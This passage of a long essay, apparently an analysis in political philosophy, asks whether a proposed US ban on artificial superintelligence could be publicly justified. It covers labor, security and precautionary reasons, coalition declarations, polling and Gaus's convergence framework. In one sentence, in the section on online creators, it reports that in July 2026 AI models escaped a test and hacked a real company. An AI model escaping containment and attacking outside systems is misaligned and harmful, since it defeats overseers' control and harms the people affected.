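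The unions write more hopefully about AI than this suggests. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes "a path where new technology makes work better and safer". The federation wants workers to have a say in research and development, in deployment and in collective bargaining, with enforcement strong enough to deter employers from violations. Its press release calls the principles a blueprint for how employers and legislators should advance AI in the workplace. A federation that wants to advance AI on fair terms is not obviously asking for a ban on its most powerful form.

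Still, a union member could develop the federation's concerns into a case for the Act. Workers who lose their jobs to AI lose their income, but AI can also hurt workers who keep their jobs. Translators have leverage in a strike only because their employer can't easily do without them. If software could do the same work for five dollars an hour, they couldn't hold out for much more than that, and their employer could keep wages down without dismissing anyone. Work also provides goods that a government check can't replace. In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog name four: excelling at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community, and gaining recognition.

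This case works only if future models threaten far more jobs than present ones do and the Act prevents this. The first claim is disputed, but moderate idealization can settle part of the dispute. Some people think there is a fixed amount of work, so every task a machine takes over is permanently lost to people. Economists have been correcting that mistake for more than a century. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be different, because it could also do whatever new work appeared, may be wrong but isn't making that mistake. As for the second claim, the Act is aimed at new and more powerful systems, so it may do little for a worker whose employer is replacing her with a model already on the market.

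Workers also have other ways to protect themselves. In 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. A screenwriter might reasonably want more contracts like that one and have no interest in the Act. For a translator whose union is weak, the Act may be the only protection available, and if she has no competing reason to reject it, her fear of losing her career is a sufficient reason to accept it. An electrician in the same federation may be earning good overtime wiring data centers. Labor reasons therefore belong to particular workers, and a federation can't hold them for all its members.

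### Security reasons

In May 2026 more than 60 of President Trump's allies signed a letter asking him to require government testing and approval of the most powerful AI models before companies release them. Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter. The signers include Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The signers argue that the most powerful systems can or soon will be able to help design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Gizmodo quotes a longer list of risks from the letter, which includes election integrity and national defense.

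The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the signers also don't trust the companies to police themselves, and complain that some have openly discussed selling their best systems to countries with different values. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes their request that the state treat powerful AI with the same care it already takes in controlling nuclear materials and certifying aircraft.

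The analogy gives better support for the principle that the state may inspect AI than for the claim that inspection would work. Almost everyone accepts that the state may inspect something that could kill thousands of strangers. But a nuclear inspector can weigh uranium, and an aircraft inspector knows which failures to prevent and has a century of crashes to learn from. An AI tester has to look for dangerous abilities in a system that might do something nobody thought to test for. The letter's argument also depends on attackers being unable to get an equally capable model from another country or as a free download.

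A citizen who is convinced on these points, say a retired Air Force officer, has sufficient reason to accept mandatory testing. It would burden him little, and he already thinks defense is the state's first job. He has less reason to accept a permanent ban, because he also cares about national strength and would ask what China would do in the meantime. Axios reports that the prevailing view in the White House was that America would win the race by keeping regulation light, and that even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval. The officer has to weigh the danger of an attack using an unchecked American model against the danger of a foreign rival with a better one. If he thinks the Act's international agreements would hold, he could accept the whole Act.

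The government has not done what the signers asked. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the executive order Trump signed on 2 June encourages developers to give the government early access to new models but doesn't require it. The order also states that it is not intended to create mandatory licensing.

The letter shows what its signers want more clearly than why they want it. Bannon had been warning about lost jobs for more than a year before he signed. Many of the other signers are pastors, and Humans First's slogan is that technology should serve humans and not replace them. A signer whose main reason was religious could agree with every sentence about bioweapons without being much influenced by them.

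### Precautionary reasons

Some people think that people shouldn't build things that nobody understands, even if they have no particular catastrophe in mind. The best-known statement of this view about AI is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause. Its signers wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". This reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring developers to show that a system is safe before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

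Governments have long accepted a weaker form of precaution. In the Rio Declaration of 1992 they agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. That rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives a more precise principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), which he adapts from Rawls. It tells a person to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If $u_i(a,s)$ is how good citizen $i$ finds the result of option $a$ when the world turns out to be $s$, she should choose the $a$ that achieves

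$$\max_{a}\,\min_{s}\,u_i(a,s).$$

This would be a terrible rule for everyday life, since it would forbid crossing the road, where the worst outcome is death. Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions. The person choosing can't assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes. She cares little about what she might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The other options have possible outcomes she can't accept. And the outcomes she considers must be realistic, which rules out alien invasions.

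A retired teacher who is content with her life might meet every condition of Gardiner's principle. She has no idea how likely an AI catastrophe is, she would be happy for the world to go on much as it is, and she can't accept a realistic chance that everyone dies. Under the principle, she should prefer the pause, and probably the ban, so she has a sufficient reason to accept them.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein objects that precaution rules out every option, including precaution itself. Going without advanced AI also has a worst case, in which a disease that AI might have cured goes on killing people or a pandemic arrives that better models would have stopped. A simple rule against taking grave risks therefore forbids both building superintelligence and refusing to build it.

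Gardiner's conditions avoid this contradiction, but they also mean that the principle doesn't apply to everyone. The translator thinks AI will help to cure her son's disease, so she cares a great deal about what she might gain beyond the guaranteed minimum. She therefore fails the second condition, and the principle doesn't apply to her. A defender of the pause can tell her that a pause would only delay a cure, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a good argument for a pause if we consider humanity as a whole, but it doesn't support a permanent ban, under which some cures might never come. Even as an argument for a pause, it fails for the translator if her son would die before the pause ends.

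### Which disputed beliefs a theorist may correct

President Trump rejects the factual claims behind several of these reasons. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes a post of 14 September 2026 in which he called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a hoax. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes him as recasting the AI safety debate in personal terms. A week before the post, according to The New Republic, former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon warned that people who build large language models say in private that the technology could be capable of killing everyone by the end of the decade. Insiders' public estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from above 10% to 70%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, gave the 70% estimate in 2024, the year he left OpenAI.

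These percentages measure different things. Some are estimates of the chance of extinction, others also include a permanent loss of control, and some are based on the assumption that companies carry on as they are. Part of the disagreement would disappear if everyone answered the same question.

The rest matters less than it seems to, at least among the insiders. Suppose that a citizen wants the Act only because it might prevent a catastrophe. Let $d_i$ be the amount by which she thinks the Act would lower the probability of catastrophe, $L_i$ what she would lose in one, and $C_i$ what the Act would cost her, all by her own standards. If she simply weighs expected losses, she has sufficient reason to accept the Act when

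$$d_i L_i > C_i.$$

If a catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad for her as the Act, she needs to believe that the Act would lower the risk by more than one percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks the Act would halve it gets a reduction of five points, and someone who starts from 70% gets 35. Both have sufficient reason. But someone who puts the risk at 70% and thinks that the Act would only move the work abroad gets no reduction at all. How well the Act would work can therefore matter more than the size of the danger. (The formula doesn't fit the nurse, who isn't weighing outcomes.)

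Trump's word "hoax" implies both that catastrophe won't happen and that the people who warn of it are making it up. The second claim is much easier to check. Kokotajlo left OpenAI expecting to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth, because he wouldn't sign a promise not to criticize the company. People rarely give up that much money to spread a story they don't believe. AI companies may have commercial motives for wanting regulation, and The New Republic reports that Trump has spent millions of dollars on technology shares, but these financial interests don't show how dangerous superintelligence would be.

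Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, offered a milder reading of Trump's words. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him as saying Trump means "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Many people who support restrictions would agree with that. If the risk is 10%, everyone will most likely survive, but a careful person may still want a law against taking it.

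Applied to beliefs about AI on both sides, moderate idealization gives roughly these results.

| Belief | Would the theorist correct it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the AI companies really fears a catastrophe | Yes | Employees have said publicly that they do |
| A 10% risk is too small to need a law | Only if she thinks that unlikely means impossible | How much risk to accept is a matter of values |
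| Experts agree that superintelligence will kill everyone | Yes | Their estimates vary enormously |
| Companies already need federal approval to release a model | Yes | The June 2026 order made early access voluntary |
| The risk of catastrophe is 1%, or 40% | No | Well-informed people hold both views |
| A ban would let China build superintelligence first | No | It is a forecast about other governments, on which informed people differ |
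| Future people matter as much as present ones | No | It is a basic moral view |
| Only God may make a mind greater than ours | No | It is a basic religious view |

People might still disagree about the risk even if they had all the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something close to this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It asked 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical, to look for the questions that best explained their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other. The sample was small, the institute had chosen people who disagreed, and later evidence may have changed some minds. But these participants had far more information and time than most citizens will have, so it would be odd to say that either group was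 making a gross error. If a catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as the Act, as assumed earlier, the sceptics would not have sufficient reason to accept the Act on these grounds, because even eliminating the risk would lower it by only 0.12 percentage points.

Philosophers disagree about whether each group should have moved toward the other's estimate on learning that equally able people disagreed. Some think rationality requires this. If they were right, a theorist could correct everyone's estimate to something near the middle, which would mostly end the dispute over facts. Others think a person who has assessed the evidence well can keep her view. A theorist who counts only gross errors as mistakes can't treat one side of this live debate as a gross error.

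By contrast, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound method for producing such numbers, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. They conclude that governments shouldn't use them to justify restrictive policies. A citizen who accepts their argument loses the reason that depended on her estimate, but she can still support the Act. If no reliable probability exists, she meets the first of Gardiner's conditions and may have a precautionary reason instead.

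The hardest case is a citizen who believes the warnings are a hoax because Trump said so. A theorist can correct her belief that everyone who gives the warnings is lying. She might then decide that they are sincere but mistaken, and the theorist would have to leave that view uncorrected, since some well-informed people share it. But suppose she has no view of her own about the danger and relies entirely on people she trusts. The theorist can't simply replace Trump with scientists he prefers, because reasonable people disagree about whom to trust. He also can't treat every choice of authority as a basic conviction, because then moderate idealization would never correct anyone who had picked up a falsehood from a trusted source. The same difficulty arises for a supporter of the Act who took the figure of 70% from a podcast and has never looked at another estimate. Convergence theorists have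 no agreed rule for such cases, even though a great many citizens have to rely on other people's word about a subject this technical.

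## What the coalitions for AI restrictions have agreed on

In 2025 and 2026, AI researchers, clergy, union officials and former national security officials signed several joint statements calling for restrictions on AI. The statements are good evidence that people can want similar restrictions for very different reasons. How much anyone can infer from them about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act depends on what the signers agreed to and whether the people they lead agree with them.

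### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatures, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The public could sign online, and the institute's list of open letters later showed a figure of 134,015.

The statement is one sentence long. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until two conditions hold. There must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in". The sentence contains no test for either condition and names nobody to judge whether they hold. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release,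 defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. (The institute's website now dates the release 27 March 2026, five months after the event.)

Hardin's list of signers includes Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, along with Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed too. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim also signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The release lists nobody from a union.

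Many signers added comments, and they gave different reasons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote about the chance of human extinction. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, wrote about dignity and justice. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI companies groom children and "turn us all into slop junkies". His complaint is a reason to want a different law, because it concerns products already on the market, which a prohibition on systems that outperform all humans would not restrict. He may well have other reasons for supporting the prohibition.

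Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Another part of his comment repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from the evangelical letter to Trump that the institute also published in 2025. An organizer may therefore have helped to write the comments in a press release, which makes them weaker evidence of people's own reasons than an interview would be.

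Russell and Moore also seem to disagree about what they signed. Russell wrote that "this is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Moore's comment reads like an argument for never building superintelligence. Both could sign because the statement sets conditions but no date. Someone who expects scientists to solve the safety problem within ten years can read it as a pause, while someone who thinks they never will can read it as a ban. The Act's sponsors made their prohibition permanent, so we can't infer from a signature on the statement whether the signer would accept the Act.

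### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration came about

Three months later the institute brought about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to agree on a longer text. Nguyen (2026), in the Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that the guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room, where church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the meeting's website, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives the dates as 26 to 28 January.

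The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because she had often seen corporate interests come to dominate AI conferences. By contrast, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all lead AI developers today, endorsed the 23 principles from the institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar.

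Leaving companies out when writing a campaign document is reasonable, but this also left out the engineers and customers whom a law would bind.

Accounts of the drafting differ slightly. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, writes that the coalition drafted the declaration over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum recalls a more open process in *Keep the Future Human*. She writes that Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, began the meeting by asking participants to identify principles. They then discussed AI's effects on the concentration of wealth and power, on human dignity, and on freedom and privacy, and the declaration appeared at the end. Those topics match three of its five headings. The institute wrote the preamble. Randi Weingarten, president of the American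 Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting although she couldn't attend.

Nguyen reports that even the least popular position in the declaration had the approval of 94% of those present. That is a striking level of agreement for such a mixed group. But people can approve nearly every item on a list while few of them approve the whole list. If a share $p_k$ of the room accepts principle $k$, the share that accepts all of them could be as low as

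$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_k (1-p_k)\Bigr).$$

With 17 principles at 94% support each, the share of people in the room who accepted all of them could be as low as zero, because a different 6% could have objected to each one. The same few people probably objected to several principles, and most of the room may have accepted all 17, but the 94% figure can't confirm this.

### Rules and aims in the declaration

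*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 33 principles on its own site. Hardin also counts 33, but the newspaper Dawn reported 34, probably because the version on the meeting's website lists a principle about honest claims for AI systems twice.

About 19 of the 33 are rules that a legislature could enforce against the people who develop or deploy AI. For example, the rules would require them to build an off-switch into powerful systems, test chatbots for effects on mental health before releasing them, and label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. Another four are about law and politics, such as the principles that AI systems must not become legal persons and that AI companies must not get government bailouts.

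The remaining ten are aims. Signers want the prosperity that AI creates to reach people broadly, and they want developers to solve real problems. Nobody could obey or break these until someone had turned them into rules, and much of the disagreement would start at that point. A member of the Progressive Democrats of America might want to share the prosperity through a tax on AI companies, which many of Bannon's listeners would oppose. (The sorting is rough, since some principles could go in more than one group. The aim of avoiding AI monopolies would become a rule as soon as somebody enforced it through antitrust law.)

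Several of the rules resemble parts of the Act, but none matches it exactly.

| Provision of the Act | Closest principle in the declaration | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | The declaration's prohibition could end |
| Ban on "precursor characteristics" | No systems that can replicate or improve themselves, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction | The Act also covers deceiving humans and helping to design weapons |
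| Pause on training above $10^{25}$ operations | None | |
| Federal review before development and release | Independent review, before development, of highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control | The declaration covers fewer systems and names no agency |
| Up to 20 years in prison for anyone who breaks or evades the ban or pause | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited child-targeted systems or catastrophic harm | The Act also covers researchers, and nobody has to have been harmed |

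The declaration's principle on superintelligence has the same two conditions as the October statement. A signer could therefore accept the whole declaration and still reject the Act because its ban is permanent, because it would pause large training runs, or because it could send an ordinary researcher to prison.

### What the signers committed themselves to

By late November 2026, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed the declaration. They include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also signed, although industry had been excluded from the meeting. The totals are not very informative, since the list of organizations includes a sports-photography website and a Canadian college, and repeats several names. Only about 90 people were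 at the New Orleans meeting, so most of the 908 signatories did not attend.

Signing also commits people to less than the text suggests. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) states in its PDF edition that signatories "agree with the spirit of" its principles. Project Liberty Institute, a signatory, added that some provisions on legal liability and competition would need more work before becoming policy.

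The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published its own statement. It too supports the spirit of the principles, and it affirms the five headings, such as "Keeping Humans in Charge", without mentioning the prohibition on superintelligence. It adds that "work is an essential element of human dignity" and lists eight policies it wants from government, including stronger bargaining rights, protection for copyright, and a voice for workers in AI research, but not a ban on superintelligence. The Institute clearly gives its own reasons for joining the coalition, but they are mostly reasons for labor law.

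Weingarten told Nguyen that the signers were a "key demanding coalition". Her union could press lawmakers about child safety on its own, she explained, but lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious organizations and some political opponents joined in. This is good politics, but it also means that a group could sign all 33 principles to gain allies for the two or three it cares about. Its signature under the others would then be like the Iowa senator's vote for the Act in return for a corn subsidy. Nothing suggests that Weingarten signed on those terms, but we can't tell from the list of names whether any groups did.

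Union members, like the electrician who wires data centers, may not share their leaders' reasons. The president of the American Federation of Teachers signed the declaration, which shows that she accepts its spirit, but some of the union's roughly 1.8 million members probably use AI every day and would like a better version of it. The institute also first listed the AFL-CIO as a signatory, when only the Tech Institute, a separate entity, had joined, and The Verge had to correct its article.

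### A coalition that split

Humans First, the group behind the May 2026 letter to Trump, started as an alliance of left and right. In March it held a meeting in a New York church. One of the organizers had become known through the anti-Trump climate group Sunrise Movement. According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, the people who came had quite different worries. Engineers from AI companies were concerned about human creativity, while some neighbors wanted to know whether new data centers would raise the price of electricity.

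A month later Humans First announced that it was now a conservative organization, led by the Trump ally Amy Kremer. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the alliance had been a great idea in theory but "it just wasn't going to work", because left and right use different language and organize in different ways. Some Trump allies suspect instead that the group is a liberal campaign presenting itself as conservative, because it grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose early funding came from the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Kremer denies having taken his money.

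On the convergence view, the split doesn't affect whether an AI law is legitimate. Two citizens can each have sufficient reason to accept a law even if they are unwilling to work together. The split matters more for whether such a law would pass and whether it would survive a change of government.

### Letters from AI employees and online creators

Employees of AI companies wrote their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. They asked governments to make a slowdown possible, arguing that no company can stop alone, according to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. By the autumn more than 1,300 employees had signed. A programmer saved a copy of the signatures on 28 July, when there were 1,134 (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of those signers, 267 were anonymous and only 70 had left a public comment, so the list doesn't show why the other 1,064 signed.

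Online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them have promoted a pledge called Team Human. Its signatories call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety planned to deliver their signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Three of the creators give different reasons for their support. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. Lindsay Nikole signed "to protect the environment" and also worries about critical thinking and creativity. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines cites a July 2026 incident in which AI models escaped a test and hacked a real company.

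These three people accept one demand for different reasons, much as convergence theorists imagine, but their reasons depend on different facts. Nikole's environmental reason holds only if a slowdown would mean fewer data centers, which it wouldn't if companies kept building them to run existing models. The Joseph's Machines creator would want more powerful models held back even if they ran entirely on solar power. An American who has signed the pledge has also asked for something Congress can't provide alone, since a national pause that other countries ignored would not be a global slowdown.

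### What the polls measured

The Future of Life Institute commissioned polls to go with both of its texts. The first was a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, published as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In the press release for the October statement, Hardin reports that 73% supported robust regulation and 5% supported the present unregulated development. On a separate question, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

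Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64% into 30% who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable. (The article discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Both groups could sign the October statement, but only the 30% chose an answer that fits the Act's permanent ban. Some of the 34% might still prefer that ban to no rule, as the convergence view requires.

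Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, summed up the poll by saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5% who favored unregulated development from 100%. But if 73% wanted strong regulation, about 22% chose neither answer, and people who were unsure shouldn't be counted as opposing a race.

This survey touched on why people favor restriction. Transformer reports that a majority of respondents called extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to develop superhuman AI. That suggests the wish to stay alive, which nearly everyone can share, may explain more of the support for restriction than the variety of the coalition's leaders implies. But people can call somebody else's reason very good without being moved by it. A very good reason also may not be a sufficient one, as the case of the translator with a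 sick son shows.

In its analysis of the same survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that most respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway. They may have meant that Congress will never pass a ban, or that a ban wouldn't work. Only the second belief would weaken a citizen's reason to accept the Act.

The polling firm Tavern Research conducted the second survey for the institute on 19 and 20 February 2026, with 1,004 likely voters and a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. In the main question, respondents chose between two descriptions. In the first, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, and society protects children and privacy and holds companies accountable. In the second, AI moves fast, government avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. The Future of Life Institute's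 *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% chose the first and 10% the second.

Those numbers would be stronger evidence if the choice had been harder. The first description mentions protecting children but no costs, such as delayed medicines or a Chinese lead in AI. People who favor light regulation also want to protect children, and would probably not describe their own view the way the second option does.

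Respondents also rated some of the declaration's principles one at a time. On superintelligence, 69% agreed with a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, while 9% disagreed and 22% did neither. The 69% is slightly higher than the 64% from the previous autumn's survey, but the surveys sampled different populations and asked different questions, so the difference doesn't show that opinion shifted.

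On punishment, 77% agreed with criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited child-targeted systems or for catastrophic harm. This is the closest either survey came to asking about the Act's prison terms, but the two are not very similar. It is easy to want to punish an executive whose product has killed people, but neither survey asked about imprisoning an engineer who trains a forbidden model and harms nobody, which the Act allows for up to 20 years.

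The two answers together also don't establish that most voters want a prohibition with criminal penalties. By the same arithmetic as for the vote in New Orleans, the share who agreed with both could be anywhere from 46% to 69%.

Supporters of both parties preferred more oversight. Of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 89% preferred the first of the two descriptions, as did 73% of Trump's. The institute's summary doesn't break the answers down by religion or union membership, so it doesn't show whether churchgoers and union members support restrictions for the reasons their leaders give.

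The institute was also trying to change public opinion while it measured it. In February it launched an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human", which according to Hardin would spend up to $8 million and was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Ten days of advertising in five states can't have changed the results of a national poll much, but later surveys in those states may partly reflect the campaign's effects. Persuading people isn't wrong, and someone who learns a fact from an advertisement may gain a new reason, but a slogan she has merely picked up wouldn't count as a reason under moderate idealization.

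Team Human cites a September 2026 survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. This is closer to the Act than anything in the institute's polls because it covers both the pause and the ban. But it doesn't measure support for the whole Act, since voters can support a ban and still oppose the penalties for breaking it.

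Even a perfect poll on the Act couldn't show that it was publicly justified. About 155 million Americans voted in 2024, so if 9% of voters reject a prohibition on superintelligence, that is about 14 million people, and the majority can't dismiss their reasons just by outvoting them. A pollster can count supporters and opponents, but someone would have to talk to them at length to learn which of their reasons they would still hold once their mistakes were corrected.

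### The data-center votes of November 2026

The 33 or so local measures against data centers that passed in the midterms are in one respect better evidence than a signature or a poll, because voters were choosing enforceable laws and would have to live with the results. But Landes found that these voters were mostly concerned about local issues such as bills and noise. The neighbors who came to the church in New York had similar concerns.

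These reasons are sufficient for many people to accept a limit on building data centers in their own county. A household that objects to the noise would be satisfied if the company put its computers somewhere else, whatever it trained on them. A longtermist would gain nothing from the move, since the company could train the same model there. The two could each have a sufficient reason to vote for the same local measure and still disagree completely about the Act.

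## How one citizen's objection can defeat a restriction

On the convergence view, a law's opponents can matter more than its supporters, even when the opponents are few. Suppose the nurse accepts the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act because she believes only God may make a mind greater than ours, while a hospital chaplain rejects it because he believes God commands people to heal the sick. A theorist who counts the nurse's reason must also count the chaplain's, since both are intelligible and both depend on a faith that many other citizens don't share. Consensus theorists count neither, so they have fewer reasons with which to justify a law but also fewer objections to answer.

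The chaplain has more power over the Act than the nurse does. Her reason justifies the Act only to her, and everyone else still needs a reason of their own. His objection makes the Act illegitimate for the whole country, unless something else he believes outweighs it. Convergence theorists call such an objection a defeater. Schultz-Bergin (2021), in *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?*, quotes the philosopher Christopher Eberle, who finds the view extremely demanding because it makes a law wrong if even one coerced citizen has a conclusive reason to reject it. Vallier defends the view but has written of its "troubling dark side".

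A little arithmetic shows how demanding it is. Suppose each of $n$ adults has an independent chance $q$ of having a defeater for some law. The chance that nobody has one is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}.$$

The United States has roughly 260 million adults. If one in a million has a defeater on average, there will be about 260 of them, and the chance of there being none is practically zero. Even if only one in a hundred million does, the chance of there being none is about 7%. (People's reasons aren't really independent, since they get them from the same churches, newspapers and universities.)

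David Enoch concludes that convergence leads to anarchism, the view that no law is legitimate. As Schultz-Bergin reconstructs the argument, Enoch thinks that everything remains controversial even after people's beliefs are moderately corrected, and that nothing controversial can be justified to everyone. Schultz-Bergin rejects both premises. He answers the second by arguing that people who disagree about which law is best may still agree that any of several laws would be better than no law. Gaus built his account of justification on this possibility.

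### Gaus's eligible set

Gaus asks each citizen to compare every proposal with having no law on the matter. Write $N$ for having no law, and $x \succ_i N$ when citizen $i$, after moderate idealization, has more reason to accept proposal $x$ than to go without a law. Her own eligible set is

$$E_i = \{x : x \succ_i N\},$$

and the proposals that could be legitimate for everyone are those in all of these sets at once:

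$$E = \bigcap_i E_i.$$

A new citizen can remove proposals from $E$ but never add one, whereas a new proposal can enlarge $E$ if it suits people whom the old ones didn't.

Schultz-Bergin illustrates this with friends choosing a restaurant. One is a committed vegan, another wants steak, and each might insist on eating only at a favorite place. They may not mean it, so what matters is whether either would rather skip the dinner, and miss the company, than eat at the other's choice. An Indian restaurant with plenty of meat and vegan dishes might suit them both, since each could decide what to eat. Similarly, a senator who says she will accept nothing less than a permanent ban may still prefer a pause to no rule.

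Without a law on advanced AI, developers would still be bound by laws against fraud and negligence. In the notes to *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, Gaus (2010) explains that "no law" need not mean chaos, because people can still coordinate through ordinary social practices. He adds that citizens must count the coercion itself against a law. Someone can therefore share the Act's aims and still reject it because of its prison terms.

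If several proposals are in $E$, most convergence theorists first drop any that everyone ranks below another member of the set. They then let a fair procedure, such as a vote, choose from the rest. In the words of Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Order of Public Reason*, a review of Gaus's book, these are the "optimal eligible proposals". A majority may pick the law it likes best from this set, but it may not go outside it. (Philosophers also dispute whether having no law is the right comparison, and Richard Arneson, in Cato Unbound's *Drawing the Baseline* (2011), calls a similar choice of baseline arbitrary.)

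### Six citizens and four proposals

A hypothetical country has six citizens and four options for advanced AI: no rule ($N$), mandatory testing before release ($T$), a pause until the government has safety rules ($P$), and a permanent ban on superintelligence ($B$). Five citizens each have a different familiar reason for restricting AI, and the sixth is an engineer who develops AI models. The table shows how they rank the options after a theorist has corrected their obvious mistakes.

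| Citizen | Ranking, best to worst | Proposals preferred to no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | P, T, N, B | P, T |
| Religious citizen | B, P, T, N | B, P, T |
| Union member | B, P, T, N | B, P, T |
| Security-minded citizen | T, P, N, B | T, P |
| Precautionary citizen | P, B, T, N | P, B, T |
| Developer | T, N, P, B | T |

Five of the six prefer the pause to no rule, but the developer would rather have no rule, so the pause isn't eligible. Three citizens oppose the ban. The longtermist doesn't want to give up what a safe superintelligence could achieve, the security-minded citizen worries about foreign rivals, and the developer wants to keep working. Only testing appears in everybody's last column, although the religious citizen, the union member and the precautionary citizen all like it least of the three restrictions.

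Without the developer, the pause and testing would both be eligible. Four of the remaining five citizens prefer the pause, so a vote would choose it. Because the developer objects, the citizens get a restriction most of them think is too weak instead of the one most of them want.

If a libertarian joins who prefers having no rule to any of the three restrictions, her eligible set is empty, so $E$ is empty too. How she ranks the restrictions among themselves makes no difference. The strength of people's preferences doesn't matter either. A developer who only slightly prefers no rule to a pause still excludes a pause from $E$, even if the precautionary citizen is terrified of going without one.

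The real Act's ban, pause and federal review could be judged separately or together. According to Schultz-Bergin, Gaus would consider them together if doing so changed both some citizen's ranking and which proposals were eligible overall. If they don't interact in this way, and federal review counts as a form of testing, then in the country of six the review would pass but the ban and the pause would fail. If they do interact, the whole package has to be better than nothing for each citizen. The longtermist might accept the package if she expects a later Congress to repeal the ban, but the developer would need some further reason to change her mind.

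### The objections that opponents raise

Real opponents of AI restrictions worry about China, lost cures, freedom and the power of the federal government. Each worry combines a factual claim, which a theorist may be able to correct, with a view about what matters.

President Trump's claim that whoever wins the AI race wins outright is an objection to slowing down. Vice President JD Vance raised a similar worry more cautiously in May 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it had to. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A theorist can correct a citizen who thinks the Act ignores China, but can't correct her forecast that the international agreements it calls for would fail.

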